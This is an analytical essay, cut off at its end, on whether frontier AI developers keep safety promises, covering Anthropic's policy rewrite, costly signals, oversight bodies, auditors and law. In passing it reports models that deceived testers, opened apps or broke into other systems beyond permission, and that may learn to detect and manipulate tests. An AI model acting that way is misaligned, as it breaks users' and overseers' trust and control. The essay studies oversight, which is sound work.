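On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Version 3.0 (2026) has a table that lists dangerous abilities and two sets of measures for each. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is stricter, and is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of these stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

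The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a system be able to make a strong argument that even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed records of all its important AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These may be excellent, but Anthropic can carry out the whole plan without meeting the standard it recommends.

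Version 3.0 also introduced two documents. Anthropic uses a Frontier Safety Roadmap to set itself public goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". It also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that readers need to judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the full version and publish an assessment.

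Anthropic has met some of these goals early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of its target. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and Anthropic itself made the comparison and judged that the system had met it.

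Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, tightening some requirements and loosening others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's board, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the trustees must approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, but it must now disclose when it has cut something from the public report. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one.

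### The promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 still contains some promises to delay. Most concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
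| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

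Frontier developers have been in the fourth situation most of the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic decides whether a few months is a significant lead.

The promise to match careful competitors is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all of them. Suppose there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it has contained the risk. The chance that all five can is only 33%. A single secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is a statement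 of intention that nobody could show it had broken.

These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's filings from before it went public. On 10 November 2026 the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Roughly, the threshold requires AI to double the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to speed it up further. The day before, in the report on its newest model, Anthropic had written that it didn't think the model had crossed the threshold, but wasn't certain.

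METR had already looked at the same evidence, with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

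### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 is more candid than most corporate announcements. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, yet those tests weren't enough to show that the danger was high. A longer laboratory study was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. Governments also moved slowly, and some became hostile to regulation.

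The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet. It decided that this would go against the policy's purpose, and publicly acknowledged the gap instead.

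The fullest defence is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, wrote in a personal capacity. He expects some readers to miss the feeling that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or committing in advance to limits it couldn't later escape. But he thinks such rigid promises can distort the assessment of risk. If finding that a model is dangerous automatically stops the company, everyone involved has a reason to find it safe. A tester with an ambiguous result knows that colleagues will lose months of work if it is read one way. Without the automatic stop, the tester can report that the danger may be serious.

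That argument is strong. NASA officials, under pressure to keep launching, explained away the shuttle's eroded seals in a similar way. But another remedy is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic has moved partway towards this. Outsiders may now review its reports, but the chief executive and another company officer still make the final decision in ordinary cases. The distortion may also have moved elsewhere. An assessor who no longer has to show that a model is safe may still have to show that its benefits justify the risk, and colleagues are waiting for that answer too.

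Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause may not help. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic makes the same argument in the policy, while conceding that "this situation has not yet arisen". A company could be right that pausing alone wouldn't be good for the world and still have made a promise that didn't last. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already its rivals. Since then, it has learned that thresholds are hard to measure and that governments didn't step in.

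Karnofsky also says that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This description fits the 2024 text much better than the 2023 text, whose exception was for an emergency. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2023 because of the promise to pause could reasonably have expected the company to keep it in the face of ordinary competition.

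### The case against it

Some critics had stopped trusting Anthropic before the rewrite. In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* on LessWrong. Samin argued that the company had departed from assurances its leaders gave early staff and supporters, including about not pushing forward the frontier of AI, and that nobody had the power to hold the leaders to such assurances. Version 3.0 came out about three months later. A critic who predicts that a company will weaken its promises deserves some credit when it weakens the most important one, but critics of Anthropic have made many predictions, and people remember the successful ones.

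The rules for changing the policy support part of Samin's case. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trustees. The trustees have gained power over outside reviews, but the policy gives them no veto over another rewrite.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the loss of the pause among nine criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted in October 2026. Calvin also objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which in his view has no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. Anthropic says in its policy that it addresses laws such as California's SB-53 in separate documents of this kind. If Calvin is right about the framework's contents, the fines for breaking a published framework probably don't enforce the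 promises most people have in mind when they praise the Responsible Scaling Policy.

In reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters on Calvin's list better, but defended the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety, and he thought this list far outweighed Calvin's.

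Mowshowitz doesn't think either list settles whether to trust Anthropic. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see. Forced decisions, good or bad, are poor evidence of character. If Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, outsiders could have compared its conduct with the text and worried less about its character. Under version 3.4, they have to trust its judgement more.

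Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's GovAI analysis found that version 3.0 removed important commitments about the future but did not lower the safeguards already in place. The text supports this, since Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and to extend them to more advanced biological threats. Customers worried about today's models therefore lost little in February 2026, while people relying on Anthropic to stop if it built something it couldn't make safe lost the most.

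### Correction or drift?

Anthropic's supporters can read this history as the honest correction of a badly designed promise, while its critics can read it as the gradual loosening one would expect from the record of companies under commercial pressure. The facts people usually cite do less to show which reading is right than either side thinks.

Anthropic has made two substantive changes to its promise to pause, in 2024 and 2026, and both weakened it. If an honest company were as likely to tighten a promise as to loosen it, it would have a 25% chance of loosening it twice in a row. If drift also made two loosenings almost certain, the evidence would favour drift by about four to one. But if the 2023 promise really was too strict, an honest company would also have loosened it both times, and the evidence would favour neither explanation.

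The timing fits drift a little better. Anthropic writes that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A sensible planner who found a flaw would do the same, but that is also the easiest time to drop a promise. The spring 2025 changes came close to when the old wording would have required more work. But Anthropic put safeguards in place when its test results were ambiguous, although it could have said that nothing had shown they were necessary.

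Anthropic's November disclosure also counts against drift. While trying to sell shares, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on forecasts and without waiting for proof. In July, it had changed the definition so that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes, and a suspicious reader might have expected that change to postpone the finding. Anthropic did have legal reasons to be frank, since companies can be sued for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom.

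Another recent test came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive had first called for this in September, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and its control of the model's behaviour. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build better ones. No policy required either step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

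Critics thought the steps were too small. Amodei had recommended that the law impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days he adopted. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of greatest danger. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, the six together would add only 12 weeks.

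In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the effect of these delays. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

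For the durability claim, though, what Anthropic gave up matters more than how much everyone else benefited. Anthropic gave up six weeks, a large part of a lead of a few months, just after its shares had begun trading. That fits the correction reading, under which the company is still willing to slow down but wants to choose when. It is also compatible with the drift reading, because Anthropic used to promise to stop until it was ready, and now offers a delay whose length it sets itself and calls its 14-day wait an experiment.

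### What each reading predicts

Past evidence fits both readings fairly well, so evaluators will learn more from decisions Anthropic has yet to make, several of which are due within months.

| Coming decision | If version 3.0 was a correction | If it was drift |
|---|---|---|
| The next Risk Report, due by February 2027 | Anthropic has outsiders review it in full, even if it could find a reason not to | Anthropic concludes that no model in the report has crossed the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply |
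| The 14-day wait | It lasts, and gets longer as models improve | It lapses or shrinks after a rival's launch |
| The training delay, planned to end in January 2027 | Anthropic extends it if security work is unfinished, as it said it would | Training begins on schedule, and Anthropic redefines what counted as finished |
| The next change to the policy | Some promises become stricter at a real cost | The promises closest to coming due become weaker |

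The Risk Report is a particularly good test of whether Anthropic is trying to preserve the purpose of its old promises, because it could avoid an outside review without breaking the rules. Anthropic has determined that it met the threshold based on its expectations of future models, but it has to seek the review only if a model in the report has crossed the threshold. A company trying to preserve the purpose of those promises would seek the review anyway.

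No single result would settle the question. Suppose an evaluator thinks the correction and drift readings are equally likely. The evaluator also thinks there is a 90% chance that Anthropic would seek a full review under the correction reading and a 50% chance under drift, since a drifting company might still want the good publicity. A full review would raise the probability of the correction reading from 50% to 64%, and a refusal would lower it to 17%. The refusal would be more informative because a company that had merely fixed a flaw would have little reason to refuse.

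An evaluator who only wants to know whether a promise will last doesn't need to settle the whole dispute. The promise to pause did not last under either reading, but the two readings have different implications for the promises that replaced it. Those should hold if Anthropic has made them realistic and weaken if competition was the real cause.

### A small family of cases

The record of these companies is short. On a strict standard, where a rewritten promise counts as a failure, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all failed, and Safe Superintelligence is untested. With no successes in three cases, the rule of succession gives the next such developer a 20% chance of keeping its central promise. A more lenient reviewer could count OpenAI as a success because its non-profit still appoints the board, leave out Anthropic because its promise never came due, and count only DeepMind as a failure.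 With one success in two cases, the same rule gives a 50% chance.

Even the three cases aren't independent evidence, because the companies grew out of one another. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did Sutskever. Leike went from OpenAI's disbanded team to Anthropic. The companies compete for the same researchers and customers, and Google, which owns DeepMind, has also invested in Anthropic. They also copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy. All three later added exceptions that apply when rivals are careless.

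Statisticians have a rough correction for cases that tend to turn out alike. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always match, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between the three cases is 0.5, which is a guess, they count as only 1.5 independent cases. Counting 1.5 failures instead of three, with no successes, would raise the strict estimate from 20% to 29%. The next developer's prospects look slightly better after this correction because a shared cause, such as the sudden commercial boom in AI after 2022, may account for much of what went wrong. But the improvement applies only if the next developer can escape that cause, and a company founded now will face the same competition.

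The list also leaves out any developers that fell behind, and they might have kept their promises better. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are on it because they stayed near the frontier, which took billions of dollars from investors and partners. A developer that kept a strict promise, stopped when it couldn't meet its own standard and fell behind would probably be too obscure by now for anyone to count.

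## What evidence would separate a real exception from a sincere believer?

A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes it is careful will behave much like one that is. It has the same aims, so it will hire safety researchers, publish a safety framework and turn down work it thinks harmful, but it lacks good judgement about its own precautions. For any piece of evidence, an evaluator can therefore ask whether a sincere but careless developer would have produced it too.

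Separating a careful developer from a sincere but careless one takes a harder test than asking whether a cynical company would have done the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of developers are careful, 50% are sincere but careless and 30% are cynical. One developer gives up a large contract on principle, which 60% of careful developers would do, along with 50% of sincere but careless ones and 5% of cynical ones. Another passes a demanding test run by outsiders, which 80% of careful developers would pass and 20% of the rest would.

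| What the evaluator should believe | Before | After the refusal | After the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 20% | 31% | 50% |
| It is sincere but careless | 50% | 65% | 31% |
| It is cynical | 30% | 4% | 19% |

The refusal almost rules out cynicism, but there is still a two-in-three chance that the developer means well and is careless.

Much of the existing work on costly signals is about motives. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET's Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, spend money at the start, for instance on a testing laboratory, or take on an ongoing cost, such as permanent monitoring. It can also pay up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models that people can inspect more easily.

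One of their examples shows how such a signal can age. They credited Anthropic with holding back its first Claude model and so not adding to the rush that ChatGPT set off in late 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. The delay may have been a fair guide to what Anthropic wanted in 2022, but it was a poor guide to how the company would compete two years later. (Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about it shortly before the board dismissed him.)

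### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance is probably the most expensive stand an AI developer has taken. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and after months of failed negotiations it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before its share sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

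Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld this one by two votes to one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

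A cost is a signal only to the extent that the company expected it. When Anthropic first refused, it could expect to lose a $200 million contract, but it may not have expected to lose billions, because nobody had used the designation this way before. (The estimate of billions comes from Anthropic, which is suing over the damage.) Since March, though, Anthropic has known the cost and has kept fighting the designation in court, although it could presumably have ended the dispute by giving in.

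Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to refuse. Refusing may have impressed customers and the researchers it wants to hire, and a weapon that killed the wrong people could have led to lawsuits and disgrace. None of these reasons seems worth billions of dollars, so a cynical company would probably have given in.

A sincere but careless company might well have refused too, because refusing takes conviction but no skill at measuring how dangerous a model is. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep these two limits under pressure, but weak evidence that its safeguards work. It also doesn't show that Anthropic will keep its other promises. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause, only weeks before it accepted the designation to keep these two limits.

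People also disagree about whether the limits were careful. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone, but only until 9 June, when it released a model of the same class for general use. The released model had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

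Publicity is the obvious rival explanation, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic didn't invent the danger, although it may have gained from describing it. It also had a legal reason to wait, because victims of an attack might have sued. Anthropic could also say the product wasn't ready, but that barely differs from the official reason if the unfinished part was the safeguards.

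This restriction separates careful developers from sincere but careless ones somewhat better than the Pentagon dispute does, even though Anthropic gave up far less. Anthropic had to notice a danger before the model had hurt anyone. A careless developer might not have run the tests, or might have trusted its existing filters and released the model on schedule. But outsiders can't tell whether two months was long enough. They would learn more from a count of how often attackers have got past the safeguards since June.

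### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it.

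When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help. But it still had other new models to sell. As Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two sister models the week before. The cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The delay probably cost OpenAI weeks of sales of one improved model.

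There are several other possible reasons for the decision:

- The model wasn't good enough to sell. Few customers want software that deceives them and opens their apps without permission.
- OpenAI wanted to look responsible. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On the other hand, the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and a company seeking credit would usually announce such a decision itself.
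- It was short of computing power. Earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for that reason, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.
- It expected the government to object. In June officials had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let them approve access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

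The first explanation is the most damaging, because a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. It counts in OpenAI's favour that its own tests found the problem, because a careless developer, however sincere, is more likely to miss deception that users haven't complained about yet. The decision would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI published the pass mark and the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 was unusually bad or was the only model held to a strict standard.

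OpenAI took two other costly steps a month earlier. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, after one of its unreleased models got into another company's systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also extended its monitoring of what models write while they reason. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability as a reason for caution.

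Any company would tighten security after a break-in, so the pause is weak evidence. The monitoring is more informative because it continually uses computing power, which OpenAI was short of in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the overhead is about 20%. If OpenAI kept the monitoring at full strength while turning away people who wanted to pay $200 a month, it made a real sacrifice, which an auditor could check in the usage records.

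### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Anthropic and OpenAI each point to a body that has some power over the company but does not have shareholders' motives. The table's description of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust draws partly on the company's 2023 account, and the table describes OpenAI's foundation as it stood after the October 2025 restructuring.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
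|---|---|---|
| Power over management | Elects some directors, eventually a majority; can demand an outside review of a Risk Report | Appoints and removes the company's directors; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Known use against management | None | None since the restructuring; the earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in 2023 and failed |
| Who can take the power away | A large enough majority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent | The foundation's own board could try, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the terms |

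If enough of Anthropic's shareholders agree, they can remove the trust that is supposed to restrain them. Anthropic called this power a failsafe because the trust was an experiment. Anyone buying the shares would need to check whether the power survived the company's stock market listing and how large a majority it requires.

OpenAI's weak point is that its overseers are largely overseeing themselves. After the restructuring, nearly every member of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, its head of safety systems explained the decision, and the coverage doesn't attribute the decision to the committee.

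A sincere but careless founder would happily create either body, because he expects to be right and doesn't expect anyone to overrule him. The body's existence is therefore weak evidence of care. Much stronger evidence would be a case where the trustees or the committee stopped something management wanted to do, management complied, and the overseers still held their power a year later. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence against a company, since a careful company's overseers would seldom need to step in.

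Overseers also depend on what the company tells them. Anthropic's policy entitles its trustees to regular briefings and the full text of each Risk Report, but Anthropic's own staff write both. Employees are another source of information, and Anthropic promises to let them report breaches of the policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients. It also promises not to impose agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Two hundred people who have read the unredacted report and are free to speak may be a better check than a handful of trustees who meet a few times a year.

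### What an outside auditor can see

An auditor with good access can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the results match the published ones, and whether anybody overruled the testers. Companies keep records of these past events. Private data of this kind helped METR question Anthropic's view of its July models.

Rare failures are harder to find. Anthropic's break-ins were four cases in 141,000 test records. An auditor who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of the four, and would have needed to read about 74,000 to have a 95% chance. So the auditor has to rely on automated searches, quite possibly using the company's own tools, and Anthropic's first search missed a case.

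An auditor can confirm from the records that a model passed every test without knowing whether the tests would catch a new kind of danger. Anthropic itself warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. That would put the auditor in the position of the regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesels, which were programmed to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. An audit also can't show what the company will do next year, when it has a different model and perhaps a different chief executive.

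Timing also matters, because a developer may already have decided to go ahead by the time outside reviewers comment. When Anthropic sends a Risk Report for full outside review, the reviewers get it within a week of the board and the trustees, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before it decides. Its terms are otherwise generous. Reviewers may see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish criticism of its reasoning, redactions and behaviour during the review.

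About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it has followed its own policy. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it shares the main weakness of the chemical industry's Responsible Care audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

If a company can choose its auditor and hire a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to report favorable results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, among factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. Auditors under the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

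For a random group of factories, the researchers changed the system by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and having others repeat some measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Judging an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke, which should, if anything, make a lenient AI auditor harder to catch.

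Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is careful, and a careful developer would get a clean report 95% of the time. If a friendly auditor would also clear 70% of careless developers, a clean report should raise the evaluator's estimate to only 25%. If a strict auditor would clear just 20% of careless developers, a clean report should raise it to 54%.

This is the main thing to look for in the newest audits. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance. The controls are meant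 to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as several of these companies' models did in the summer.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Signing the pledges is almost no evidence of which company is careful, since SpaceX, whose AI division got an F in the July ratings, signed the same terms as Anthropic. Missing the deadline for hiring auditors would be informative, because hiring somebody is easy. Once the auditors are hired, an evaluator should want to know who they are, whether they can publish, and who can dismiss them.

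Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its Risk Reports are a partial answer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. They shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. But Anthropic proposes the reviewers, and the trustees approve them. That is better than letting the chief executive decide alone, but much weaker than the random assignment used in Gujarat. Anthropic also admits that no well-established organisations do this kind of work yet, so there may be few candidates to assign.

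In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far an audit can be relied on. The lowest, which they regard as a realistic baseline for now, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Labels like these would help readers of the coming reports, because "an outside auditor found no serious problems" could describe a fortnight of interviews or a year of unannounced inspections.

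### What the law adds

Legal duties apply to both careful and careless developers, so compliance doesn't show which kind a developer is. But these duties can make other evidence more reliable. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A specific claim therefore deserves somewhat more weight now than it did in 2024.

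That ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, but it means that a developer that sincerely and plausibly misjudges its own safeguards hasn't broken the law. SB-53 also doesn't require an independent audit, and the state's yearly incident summaries will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to use them to compare companies.

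The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send regulators a report on the risks of their most powerful models and use independent outside evaluators. They can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are so few, companies may use that second exception often. Since August 2026, regulators have been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the Act, which for a large developer could be far more than California's $1 million.

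OpenAI keeps its legal duties separate from its own rules, as Anthropic does. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework covers its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework is more useful for identifying an exception, because every large developer has to do what the law requires. But OpenAI can also change that framework more freely, and it announced in August that it was rewriting it.

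International declarations provide less evidence. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta didn't sign, but the terms are so loose that this is hardly evidence against them.

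### The evidence in order

This list ranks evidence from weakest to strongest for judging whether a developer's care is good enough. If the question is only whether the developer will keep a particular promise, the sixth item would be among the strongest. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring items could swap places in a particular case.

1. **A general statement of care.** Careless developers make it about as often as careful ones.
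2. **A signature on a pledge that nobody checks.** It costs almost nothing, and companies with very different records sign the same text.
3. **Compliance with the law.** Every large developer has the same duties. A serious breach would tell an evaluator much more.
4. **An oversight body that has never overruled management.** Founders who are sure of their own judgement lose nothing by creating one.
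5. **A clean report from an auditor the company chose and pays.** The auditor has seen private records but wants to be hired again.
6. **An expensive refusal or delay.** Few cynics would pay for it, but sincere believers would, whether or not their safeguards work.
7. **Bad results that the developer found and published itself.** It had to search well enough to find them, and a careless developer often wouldn't.
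8. **A decision that overseers forced on management and made stick.** Safety then no longer depends only on the founders' opinion of themselves.
9. **Critical findings and good ones from reviewers the company didn't choose.** With full access and the right to publish, they can catch mistakes that everyone inside has missed.
10. **Several years of outside measurements, made the same way at every company and partly without warning.** Good intentions can't produce a good record here, because misplaced confidence would show up as failed tests. No developer has such a record yet.

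## Does being more careful than rivals justify taking part?

Suppose the evidence shows that a developer really is more careful than its rivals. It could still make the world more dangerous by joining the race, so its net-effect claim needs an argument of its own. The usual one has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever this developer does.
2. If it stays out, less careful companies will do the work it would have done.
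3. From the frontier, it can do safety research on the strongest models and influence laws and rivals.
4. These benefits outweigh any harm it does by adding to the competition.

Anthropic's version of the argument relies mostly on influencing rivals. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that by building AI carefully, the company could leave the world safer than if it had never existed. He expects rivals to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and to copy practices that attract good researchers. He calls this a race to the top, and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In September he had described the company's approach as a middle way. He wrote that building too fast is reckless, but that not building deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

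### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

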